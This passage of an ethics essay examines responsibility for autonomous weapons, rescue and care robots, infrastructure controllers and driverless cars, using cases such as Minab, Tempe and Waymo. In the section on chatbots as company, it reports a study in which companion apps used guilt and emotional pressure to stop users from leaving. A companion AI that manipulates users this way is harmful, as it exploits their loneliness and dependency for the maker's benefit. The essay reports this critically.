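The fourth case involved decision support, not autonomous attack. The United States used Maven, a Palantir system, in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

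A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. That is a lot to check, but many officers can work at the same time, so the school may still have been checked properly. Sparrow raised the problem in 2007, when he asked whether a fighter pilot who relies on a computer to tell friend from foe is still responsible if the computer is wrong. The answer for Minab depends on facts that are not yet public, including whether Maven suggested the school at all. If officers ignored warnings or nobody updated the records, people are to blame in the ordinary way, and the software may have made their carelessness more deadly by speeding up the process.

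| Case | Did the system learn? | Did it choose the target? | What did people do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South African gun, 2007 | No | No | Aimed, repaired and fired it |
| Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020 | Probably before release | Unknown | Programmed and launched it; the rest is unknown |
| Final guidance in Ukraine | Typically before the flight | No, it followed a marked target | Chose the target |
| Maven and Minab, 2026 | Before use; later learning is unknown | It supported targeting; its part in this strike is unknown | Ordered the strike |

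None of these systems is known to have understood what it was doing, as Sparrow's hypothetical aircraft did, or to have changed its own rules in the field. The closest these cases come to a responsibility gap is a lack of evidence. Investigators cannot say who was responsible for an attack in Libya if they do not know whether a person was controlling the weapon, and armies have little reason to tell them.

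### The talks in Geneva

States discuss limits on autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols already restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In autumn 2026, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, and five opposed it. The convention's review conference then met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts now has two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

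Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and the convention works by consensus, so a few states can block what most want. *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, reports that Russia drew out the talks. It also counts Ukraine among the states that supported or were open to a protocol, although few countries have more immediate use for such weapons.

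Supporters of a treaty argue that machines cannot reliably make the judgements that the law of war requires, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is out of proportion to the military gain. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, warns of unlawful killings, biased algorithms and weaker accountability, and calls for rules before armies come to depend on the weapons. The UN human rights office fears that criminals and armed groups will get hold of them. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest.

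The United States and Russia have long argued that existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons, which is true, and that new binding rules are unnecessary or premature. American officials have also argued that autonomy can make attacks more precise. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) makes the related moral argument that a commander who rejects a more precise AI weapon because an older method feels safer is morally responsible for the deaths she could have avoided.

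How reliably an autonomous weapon can identify its targets depends on where it is used. Sparrow accepts that machines may identify submarines, aircraft or tanks very reliably in places with few civilians. He doubts that they can do so in a city, or tell when a soldier is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. These differences support rules like those the Red Cross proposes more than either a total ban or no new rules.

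Military competition is harder to deal with. If every army fears being slower than its rivals, each may adopt weapons that all of them would prefer to do without. A binding treaty could help them all refrain. But a drone that waits for human approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other. Governments that expect their rivals to cheat have a reason to refuse a treaty they would otherwise want, so its supporters need a credible method of inspection as well as a good moral case.

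Even a strict treaty on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves might not cover a system like Maven, because people still order the strikes. It could also encourage armies to keep a person to approve targets, with about a minute for each one.

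## The record of machines in disaster rescue and caregiving

Sparrow objected to autonomous weapons partly because they kill people and partly because there may be nobody responsible for their choices. With machines built to help people, we can consider the second objection on its own. A rescue robot has to reach one person before another, and a care robot may spend more time with an old woman than her nurses do. If these machines raise some of the same problems as weapons, those problems can't come only from violence.

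### How much rescue robots decide

Rescue teams first used robots at a disaster site in 2001, in the ruins of the World Trade Center. People still steer most rescue robots. Two weeks after a fire at a German chemical plant in late 2024, a damaged reactor there contained a gas that could explode if the reactor was knocked. Staff needed to open a valve to let in an inert gas, but nobody could safely go within about 200 metres.

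*Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) describes how operators used a small robot's cameras to drive it through the dark building. It reached the reactor after about ten minutes and opened the valve with a loop of metal rope. The researchers had built a sensor module with software to help operators navigate, but they removed it because they could not set up the Wi-Fi link it needed in time and the corrosive air would have damaged it. The robot made no decisions, so any blame would have belonged to people if it had set off the gas.

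Drones find survivors in a similar way. After two earthquakes struck Venezuela in June 2026, rescuers used drones about 20 centimetres wide that fly through gaps in rubble and send back thermal video. El Espectador's *54 horas contra el reloj* reports that the UN's humanitarian chief, Tom Fletcher, credited them with finding people. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli drone tech helping Mexican rescuers in Venezuela* reports that another company's drones helped save a man who had spent more than 72 hours under rubble. When an earthquake hit Colombia that August, the government took more than 54 hours to accept foreign rescue teams, and machines did not contribute to that delay.

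Software has a larger role in deciding where help goes first. CLARKE, a program from Texas A&M University, classifies damage to buildings and roads in drone images. It learned from images of more than 21,000 houses in ten disasters, and it produces in minutes an assessment that used to take 18 to 24 hours, according to Texas A&M Stories' *Texas A&M disaster-response AI gains national recognition, expanded use among emergency responders* (2026). Responders used it after two hurricanes in 2024. Emergency managers still choose where to send crews, but they may have no other overview of the area in the first hours, so people on a street that the program wrongly marks as undamaged could wait a long time for help.

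People also choose where search robots start, a decision that *Optimizing Start Locations in Ergodic Search for Disaster Response* (2025) describes as a matter of human expertise. Ground robots have played little part in real city searches involving several teams, according to *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search* (2026).

### The Triage Challenge

The most advanced rescue machines have so far worked mainly in simulations. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a three-year competition, the Triage Challenge, for machines that find casualties, assess their injuries and help medics decide whom to treat first. About 500 volunteers played the wounded at the final in Texas in November 2026. RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, won the $1.5 million prize with drones and three robot dogs.

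The robots measured people's pulses without touching them. Each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of a person's face. A camera records the colour over time, and software finds the frequency at which it varies most strongly. A frequency of 1.2 cycles per second means a pulse of 1.2 × 60 = 72 beats per minute. A second camera measured breathing from the movement of the chest. A program called Morty combined the observations with statistics from real trauma cases to recommend who should leave first. Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026) reports that the medics saw the results on a map and made the decisions.

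RoboScout and its medics found every casualty, while medics working without machines found about half. TecnoAndroid's *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* adds that the team stopped treatment five minutes before the end of the final to review its priorities, and caught three cases of hidden internal bleeding. The results are impressive, but actors with painted wounds are easier to study than real casualties. Jeremy Pamplin, the doctor who manages the programme, wants researchers to check the models on real patients.

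The machines had to pass the opening tests on their own, but in the exercises with medics the team controlled them manually for nearly 40% of each run. DARPA's *Systems Competition* describes a 15-point bonus for teams whose machines operated autonomously for at least 60% of a scenario. The bonus rewards autonomy whether or not it helps a casualty, which is reasonable in a research contest. But a fire service that bought equipment on the same basis would be paying to remove human control for its own sake.

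Derek Paley, who leads RoboScout, said nothing worked on the first day of the contest. His team retrained the models overnight and went on to win. The team chose when to retrain the models and could test them before using them, so Matthias's argument about machines that learn in operation does not apply. A responsibility gap would be more likely if the robots retrained themselves between casualties.

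In the competition, robots on the ground had to stay at least two metres from the wounded. Peck (2026) reports in *DARPA launches search for robot medics to treat battlefield casualties* that DARPA is now looking for robots that would drag people to safety, inject drugs and form splints around broken limbs. Pamplin warns that moving someone without knowing exactly what is wrong can injure or kill them. A medic has a chance to notice if a robot reports a wrong pulse, but a robot that drags someone with a broken neck harms them directly.

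### What worries rescue workers

Harbers and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Ethical Landscape of Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue*, held workshops with rescue workers to find out which values matter to them and where those values conflict. One conflict was between the safety of rescuers and the quality of contact with victims. A robot can enter places that would kill a firefighter, but using one may make it harder for medical staff to assess or reassure the victim. Meeting a robot can also shock someone who is trapped, hurt and alone. Another worry was that people misjudge what robots can do, so they may give a robot a job it will fail at or leave it unused when it could help.

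Philosophers and engineers have written little about the ethics of rescue robots. Battistuzzi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa searched five databases for their 2021 review and found 429 entries, only six of which met their criteria. Their search covered only peer-reviewed work in English that used terms such as "rescue robot", but the literature still seems far smaller than the one on weapons. The six papers raised seven concerns: fairness, false expectations, the replacement of workers, privacy, responsibility, safety and trust. Only one of the papers examined robots in actual use.

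Fairness came up most often. In an example by Brandão and colleagues, a drone searches for victims and delivers medicine, returning to the city centre to recharge. Many students live in the centre, and older people live further out. If the drone is instructed to find as many people as possible, it will mostly find the young, who are more likely to survive anyway. This happens even if nobody intended it, because of the instruction and the position of the charging station, both of which people chose and could change.

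In another of the six papers, Carlsen and colleagues noted that when a robot can learn, its previous owners may also be responsible for what it does. If a fire brigade buys a used robot that learned at its last posting to ignore faint sounds, the fault may lie with someone the brigade has never met. Blame is then harder to trace, but this is a problem of many hands, not a true responsibility gap.

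### Matching a medic's values

Engineers can check whether a robot measured a pulse correctly, but experts may disagree about which of two patients to treat first. DARPA (2022) launched a programme called *In the Moment* for decisions with "no agreed upon right answer". Its approach is to measure how a particular person makes such decisions and then adjust an AI system to decide as that person would. DARPA describes the central question as whether this alignment makes people more willing to delegate decisions to the system.

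McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, present results from 64 military medical staff. The researchers first assessed each person on attributes such as these:

- **Merit focus.** How far a patient's responsibility for the situation affects their priority.
- **Affiliation focus.** How far the person favours patients from their own unit.
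- **Personal safety.** How far the person puts their own safety first.
- **Search or stay.** How far the person would look for more casualties instead of treating those already found.

The participants then saw the choices of several AI decision-makers, some closer to their own profile than others, and rated how much they trusted each one. When they had to choose between an aligned system and an unadjusted one, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. But their trust ratings correlated only weakly with alignment (0.22 and 0.23), which accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust.

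More seriously, the person who trusts the system is not the one who needs treatment. A medic who favours her own unit may well prefer a program that does the same, but a wounded stranger has no reason to. The First Geneva Convention lets medics set the order of treatment only on urgent medical grounds, so favouring one's own unit is hardly one of several right answers. The choice between searching and staying is a better example of a question with several right answers, since decent and well-trained medics can disagree about it.

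Alignment does help with responsibility, because if a program decides as a named medic would, she can recognise the reasons behind its choices and explain them to others. This comes close to the tracking condition in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory of meaningful human control. But her biases would then affect every patient the program assesses, possibly many more than she would ever treat. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) reports that the programme's second phase has moved from triage to cybersecurity.

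### Two collapsed rooms

Suppose a robot has time to search only one of two rooms before a building falls. There is a 60% chance that the first room contains one survivor, and a 25% chance that the second contains three. Otherwise each room is empty. The robot will save anyone in the room it searches, and anyone in the other will die.

| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that anyone is there | 60% | 25% |
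| Survivors, if anyone is there | 1 | 3 |
| Expected survivors | 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 |
| Chance of saving nobody | 40% | 75% |

A robot that maximises expected survivors searches the second room, because over 100 such disasters this would save about 75 people, compared with 60 if it always chose the first. A robot that maximises the chance of saving at least one person searches the first room. Both rules are sensible, and the robot's sensor data cannot show which is right.

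The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that numbers should not settle such choices, because each person loses only his or her own life and nobody suffers the combined loss. He would toss a coin to give each person an equal chance, which here would save 0.675 people on average. A lottery weighted by expected survivors would choose the first room four times in nine and save about 0.683. The weighted lottery would save about seven fewer people in every 100 disasters than always searching the second room, but it would give the person in the first room a chance of rescue. Seven lives seem a lot to lose for a chance she would never know she had been given. Still, someone could accept these figures and think that fairness requires a lottery.

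The estimates matter as much as the rule. The second room has more expected survivors only if the chance that it is occupied is above 20%, since 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. An estimate of 25% is only five percentage points above that, and a robot working from faint sounds in a ruined building could easily be wrong by more. Its errors may also be biased. If the robot relies on mobile phone signals, it will tend to undercount small children and very old people.

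Suppose the robot searches the second room and finds it empty, and a woman dies in the first. Her brother asks why nobody came for her. The robot's records contain the two figures and the rule, but they can't justify the rule, because someone chose to count expected survivors instead of the chance of saving anyone. The incident commander who sent the robot in under that rule owes him a reason, and the manufacturer owes him an account of how the robot arrived at 25%. Baum and colleagues defend this strict answerability, which does not depend on fault.

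With a working radio, the commander could read two numbers and choose the room herself in seconds. But at the German chemical plant, rescuers had to abandon an indoor drone flight because the signal was too weak. A robot that may lose contact needs a rule in advance, so a rescue service should discuss the rule with the public before a disaster, when nobody yet knows who will be in which room.

The case resembles Sparrow's in that a machine's choice leads to a death and an unprepared organisation may have nobody ready to explain it, which can happen without violence. But the falling building, not the robot, kills the woman, and the choice expresses no contempt for her. Her claim to fair consideration is weaker than an enemy soldier's claim not to be killed after surrendering. A service that treats her fairly and still fails to save her has not wronged her.

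A firefighter who chose the wrong room might think about it for years. The philosopher Bernard Williams called this agent-regret, the pain of having caused something terrible even without fault, as when a careful lorry driver runs over a child. The brother may find some comfort in knowing that the choice pained the person who made it. The robot cannot give him that comfort, but sparing firefighters such memories is also a reason to use it.

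### A robot seal in dementia care

Caregiving lasts for months or years, so a machine's inability to feel may matter more there than in rescue. The best-known care robot is PARO, a furry machine shaped like a baby seal that moves and cries when people touch or speak to it. It also learns in a simple way, tending to repeat whatever it was doing when someone stroked it. A nurse who watches it for several weeks could therefore count it as adaptable in Floridi and Sanders's sense.

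Wendy Moyle and colleagues tested PARO in a trial published in 2017, with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. They randomly assigned each home to one of three groups, which prevented residents with different treatments from sharing a seal. Residents in the first group had a PARO for 15 minutes, three times a week, for ten weeks. The second group had the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, which let the researchers distinguish the effect of the robot from that of a soft toy. The third group received their usual care.

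Residents looked at and talked to PARO, the working robot, more than the toy. On video, residents with PARO also showed more pleasure and less agitation than those receiving usual care. But PARO did not clearly improve mood or agitation more than the toy, and agitation scores on a standard questionnaire did not differ among the three groups. The robot seems to hold attention well. Much of its other benefit may come from having something soft to hold, which a toy provides for far less money and with fewer questions about machines.

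For his book *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), James Wright studied how robots affected the working day in a Japanese care home. Trials with short, scheduled sessions reveal little about this. The home tried PARO, a lifting machine called Hug, and a humanoid robot called Pepper that led exercise classes. Staff soon stopped using Hug because it was cumbersome and took time away from residents. Pepper needed a staff member beside it to get people to join in. One resident kept trying to remove PARO's fur, and another became so attached to the robot that she would not eat or go to bed without it.

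Wright concluded that the robots made more work for carers, who had to move, clean, charge and supervise them. The staff had less time, and the machines took over some of the more sociable parts of the job. This weakens the common argument that care robots free staff to spend time with residents. However, the findings come from one care home and may not apply elsewhere, and later machines may be easier to use.

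### Chatbots as company

Many people now get company from software with no body. Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) that talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. Feeling heard helped explain the effect. The results were mostly short-term, and someone who feels less lonely after a conversation with a chatbot may still have nobody to visit them in hospital.

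A longer experiment by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) was less encouraging. They asked 981 people to use a chatbot daily for four weeks, varying whether the chatbot spoke or wrote and what participants discussed with it. By the end, those who used it most were lonelier, depended on it more and socialised less. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. At first, voice chatbots seemed to help more than text ones, but the advantage faded among heavy users.

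Such changes are easy to miss at the design stage. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), a review of research on social robots, distinguishes values that designers set in advance from those that emerge as people use a robot, such as fairness, dependency and autonomy. The woman who would not eat without PARO shows such dependency, but a designer who tested the seal with her for an afternoon might have seen only that she was content.

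Companies may also profit from users' dependency. In another 2025 study, De Freitas and colleagues examined how companion apps responded when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies used emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. A friend who did this would be needy or manipulative. A chatbot may have no desires, but the company that makes it wants users to stay. That company is easy to blame because it can see what its product does to keep people talking and can stop it. Some chatbot makers already face lawsuits over harm to users.

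### Deception, dignity and unmet need

Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that replacing human company with robots in aged care is unethical even if it makes people happy. In their view, a good life requires that others care about us, not just that we believe they do. Because a robot can't care, they argue, someone who feels loved by one is mistaken, and the people who gave it to her have encouraged the mistake.

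The argument is stronger when a resident believes that the robot loves her than when she knows that PARO is a machine and enjoys it as she might enjoy a doll. Dementia makes the distinction difficult, since a resident may know in the morning that PARO is a machine and forget by evening. Matthias argued in 2015 that it is morally permissible for a care robot to mislead a patient under some conditions. Relatives already have to decide whether to mislead when a widow with dementia asks when her husband is coming home, and many kind people do not correct her each time.

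Sparrow and Sparrow's second objection, which does not depend on deception, is that robots could reduce older people's human contact. A cleaner may be one of the few people an old man sees all week. If a robot cleans his floors instead, he loses that visit. The cleaner's conversation was never part of the contract, so an accountant comparing the cleaner with the robot would not notice the loss.

Amanda and Noel Sharkey (2012) shared the worry about isolation and added concerns about dignity, privacy and liberty. A robot that lifts a woman without consulting her treats her like an object. One that turns off a forgotten cooker is useful, but one that physically stops her from climbing on a chair begins to control her. They did not reject care robots, which can also help people live independently. Dignity can also be a reason to use machines, since some people would rather be washed by a machine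 than by a stranger.

Aimee van Wynsberghe (2013) proposed that designers start from the elements of good care, which she took from the political theorist Joan Tronto: attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. She compared two devices for lifting patients, an autonomous robot and a powered suit that a nurse wears. Both protect the nurse's back, but with the suit the nurse still holds the patient and can notice if the patient is frightened. This is a useful way to compare designs, though Wright's study suggests that speed matters too. A member of staff operated Hug and stayed with the resident throughout, but the staff still abandoned it because it was too slow.

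Defenders of care robots point to people who have no one to care for them. Japan's health ministry estimated in 2024 that the country would need about 570,000 more care workers by 2040. Without a robot, many old people may be left alone, which avoids deceiving them but does them no good. Jason Borenstein and Yvette Pearson argued in 2010 that robots could also give relatives more freedom, so that they might visit by choice rather than to do chores such as changing the sheets.

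The shortage of human carers is a strong reason to permit care robots, but it does little to justify no longer hiring people. The shortage results partly from decisions about wages, immigration and public spending, so a government that used robots to justify leaving posts unfilled would be adding to the need it claimed to meet. A fair comparison would therefore measure care robots against the human care a society could reasonably provide, as well as the care people get now.

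### Whether a carer must be able to feel

Sparrow and Sparrow would object to PARO, the robotic seal, as a substitute for people even if every session went well, because of what the machine is. Nel Noddings, in *Caring* (1984), described care as a relation in which the carer attends so closely to another person that his needs begin to move her. On this account, a machine that can't be moved by a person's needs can deliver food and medicine on time but can't care.

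Mark Coeckelbergh replied in 2010 that such a standard would condemn much existing human care. A tired nurse may feel nothing for the patient whose bandage she changes, but he still benefits from her visit. In 2017, Darian Meacham and Matthew Studley went further, arguing that care depends on how movements and gestures appear to the person receiving it, not on what goes on inside the carer, and that a robot could therefore in principle take part in a caring relationship.

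A case from a London neurological ward gives Noddings some support. A patient taking drugs for tuberculosis kept complaining of nausea, which the nurses dismissed as exaggerated. A nursing auxiliary believed her, having once taken such drugs herself and remembering how sick they had made her. The auxiliary had little status on the ward and struggled to make anyone listen, but her own experience gave her a reason to keep arguing.

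A machine might have done as well at getting the patient her medicine. Nausea is a known side effect of these drugs, and a program could have checked her complaint against medical records without any prejudice about her. It might even have been more persuasive, since doctors may trust a computer record more than an auxiliary. The patient could therefore have received her medicine without anyone feeling anything. But the auxiliary also let her know that someone who understood was on her side, and a program that has never been sick could only imitate that.

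Being cared for also matters because the carer gives something up. A daughter who spends Sunday afternoon with her father could have spent it elsewhere, and he knows this. PARO, a robotic seal, makes no such sacrifice. It can still give a resident something to look after, which may explain part of its appeal, although on the most common view of moral standing it is not a being she can comfort.

Carers who have feelings can resent their patients. On the same London ward, the staff disliked a patient in a wheelchair who constantly gave them orders. One day he called for help from a commode behind a curtain, and the nurses walked up and down laughing and ignored him. A robot with no feelings to hurt would have gone to help him.

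## The record of machines that run infrastructure

Machines that run cooling plants, power grids and traffic make small adjustments all day, often alongside other machines, and harm may come from the combined effect of those adjustments. People can therefore seldom identify a definite moment of failure and ask who was to blame, as they can when a robot ignores a patient's call.

### Small adjustments

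Google's system for cooling its data centres is one of the best-documented learning controllers. In 2016 Google used neural networks trained on the cooling plants' past data to recommend settings to staff. In 2018 the company announced that the system was controlling plants directly. Every five minutes the system collects readings from thousands of sensors, such as temperatures, pump speeds and power use. It predicts how much energy different combinations of settings would use, rejects any that would break a safety limit or whose effects are too uncertain, and picks the most efficient of the rest. It may change only equipment settings, within limits that staff choose. A local control system checks each instruction before carrying it out. Staff can take back control at any time, and ordinary automatic controls take over if the connection fails.

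Google reported that energy savings rose from about 12% to about 30% over nine months as the networks trained on more data. One operator was amazed that the system had learned to use winter weather to make the water colder than normal. Nobody had programmed it to do this, so it resembles Matthias's learning lift, though it could act only within limits the staff had set.

A system that acts every five minutes makes 288 choices a day. Suppose that over several months each choice saves a little energy and leaves slightly less spare cooling, until the servers overheat on a hot afternoon. An investigator might find no single choice that was wrong. It would make more sense to blame whoever set the safety margin, or failed to notice that the plant always ran close to it. Small changes in water temperature could therefore lead to serious harm. When data centres serving Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals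 in London overheated in the July 2022 heatwave, staff lost access to patient records and had to work on paper.

Learning software has less direct control over power grids. Grid operators must keep supply equal to demand at every moment, and they use learning mainly for forecasts, such as how much electricity the wind will generate tomorrow. Conventional software and human controllers then act on the forecasts. At the edges of the grid, programs from many companies control when batteries charge. If 100,000 home batteries each start drawing 5 kilowatts when the price drops, demand jumps by 500 megawatts, about the output of a medium-sized power station. This could overload the network even if every program is working properly.

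Google's Green Light project uses driving data to recommend new timings for traffic lights, and city engineers decide whether to adopt them. Because engineers make the final decision, responsibility looks clearer. But a timing that saves drivers a few seconds may keep pedestrians waiting longer, thousands of times a day, without any engineer intending to put drivers first.

### A death in Tempe

The record for driverless cars is much fuller, because US regulators require companies to report crashes. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argued that Uber and the Arizona authorities bore some of the blame. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found much evidence to support their argument.

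The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. Its software classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. The software could recognise pedestrians, but its design did not account for one crossing away from a crosswalk. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe, and relied on the human operator to step in. Uber's system also deactivated the Volvo's own emergency braking.

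The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash, or make it less severe, if she had been watching the road. It named her inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement. Uber had stopped putting a second operator in its cars and rarely checked its recordings to see whether operators were paying attention.

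The NTSB determines the probable cause of a crash but does not assign blame, and US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. In 2019 a county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors charged the car's operator with negligent homicide, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

### The nearest human

Several years before that conviction, Elish (2019) warned in *Moral Crumple Zones* that operators might take the blame for such crashes. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Similarly, a moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. Blaming the person protects the technology's reputation.

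Elish's two main examples involve conventional automation. In 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

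In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft rather than flying by hand. Elish points out that automation often leaves people to watch for hours and then take over in an emergency, which they do badly. Under certification rules, an autopilot that hands over control with the required notice has worked correctly, so a handover that goes wrong counts as the pilot's failure.

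Operators do not always take the blame. Newspapers blamed the computer for the overdoses from the Therac-25 radiation machine. Elish thinks this was partly because the public heard about the overdoses late, after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. If she is right, a company has a strong interest in what people believe in the first week after an accident.

The Tempe case fits Elish's idea only in part. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked information, but the woman in the Uber car could have looked at the road. She chose to watch a show instead, and she is to blame for that under nearly any theory of responsibility. But the NTSB called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation, and Uber could have planned for it. If responsibility is not a fixed amount to divide, as Baum and colleagues argue, her guilt did not reduce Uber's. People can easily conclude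 that it did when the criminal record names only her, especially since experiments have found that people blame a car's software less when a human shares control.

### Waymo's record

When a driverless taxi crashes, it has no driver to blame. Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. By its own analysis, Waymo had 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million driverless miles through June 2026, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over 271.3 million miles, that is about 182 crashes instead of 1,023, or 82% fewer.

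The human injury-crash rate of 3.77 is partly an estimate. Drivers do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raised the official rate to compensate, which makes its own rate look somewhat better by comparison. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, independently reached a similar result. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police. The second figure varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily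 and other companies do not, so nobody can make the same comparison for them.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that driverless cars often travel empty, so their crashes can injure fewer people. This probably explains some of the reduction in injuries, but it cannot explain why Waymo had only seven crashes that injured pedestrians when its benchmark predicted 93.

Other drivers often ran into the back of Google's early test cars and took the blame. Elish wondered whether the cars' unusual driving had confused them. The full IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human-driven ones, so driverless cars do not seem to provoke these crashes now. They still prevent a smaller share of rear-end crashes than of other kinds. In Waymo's figures, injury crashes in which one vehicle hit the back of another fell by 48%,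 while those at intersections fell by 96%.

### The freeway ban

Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the state banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. It said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

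Waymo had already paused freeway rides after similar incidents in the spring, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars because the software had failed to recognise construction zones and ramp closures. The regulator said the November incidents happened despite these corrections.

The regulator banned the whole fleet, not just the four cars involved, because all the cars run the same software. For this purpose it treated the fleet as a single driver. It also acted without waiting for an injury or assigning blame. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would call this a response to a control gap, in which a machine is riskier than it should be.

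The freeway ban is also a heavier penalty than a traffic fine, because it costs a taxi company business until the company solves the problem. California's 2026 rules allow police to cite driverless cars for moving violations, but Phil Koopman, an expert on their safety, says in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company. He says the important question is what happens as a result of the citation.

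### What a lower total leaves out

Total harm can rise even when the crash rate falls. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, even though the rate per mile was falling. Total harm probably fell if the passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, but it may have risen if they would have taken a train.

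Suppose the total does fall. *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* quotes Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complaining that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but accept the deaths that human drivers cause. This is a fair reply to someone who wants to ban the cars after a single crash, but it is less clear what it offers the person who was in the crash.

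*In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* (Baron) mentions a cyclist who was badly hurt in San Francisco. In her lawsuit she says that a Waymo car stopped in a no-stopping zone beside a bike lane and a passenger opened a door into her path. Her complaint is about where this car stopped, and Waymo's 86% reduction in crashes that injure cyclists is not an answer to it. The reduction would be a good answer if she objected to the city having driverless cars at all, since the cars probably made her safer before the accident. But Waymo still owes her an explanation for the stop, just as a surgeon with an excellent record owes one to a patient in whom he left a swab.

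The people who benefit from the cars cannot speak up for them in the same way, because nobody can tell who would have been in the 841 crashes that did not happen. The injured cyclist may have been spared one of those crashes in an earlier year. Regulators therefore have reason to look at crash rates as well as victims, but this does not show that the company has treated the cyclist properly.

Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, said in 2025 that she believed society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi as long as companies were transparent about safety. Even if she is right, the dead person's family could accept the use of robotaxis and still want to know why the car did what it did. A driverless car's sensors record a crash in far more detail than a shaken driver remembers, but the recording could help the family only if the company lets them see it.

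### An aircraft that did not learn

The Boeing 737 MAX is a useful comparison because the software at fault followed fixed rules. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. A program called MCAS was supposed to push the nose down if it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

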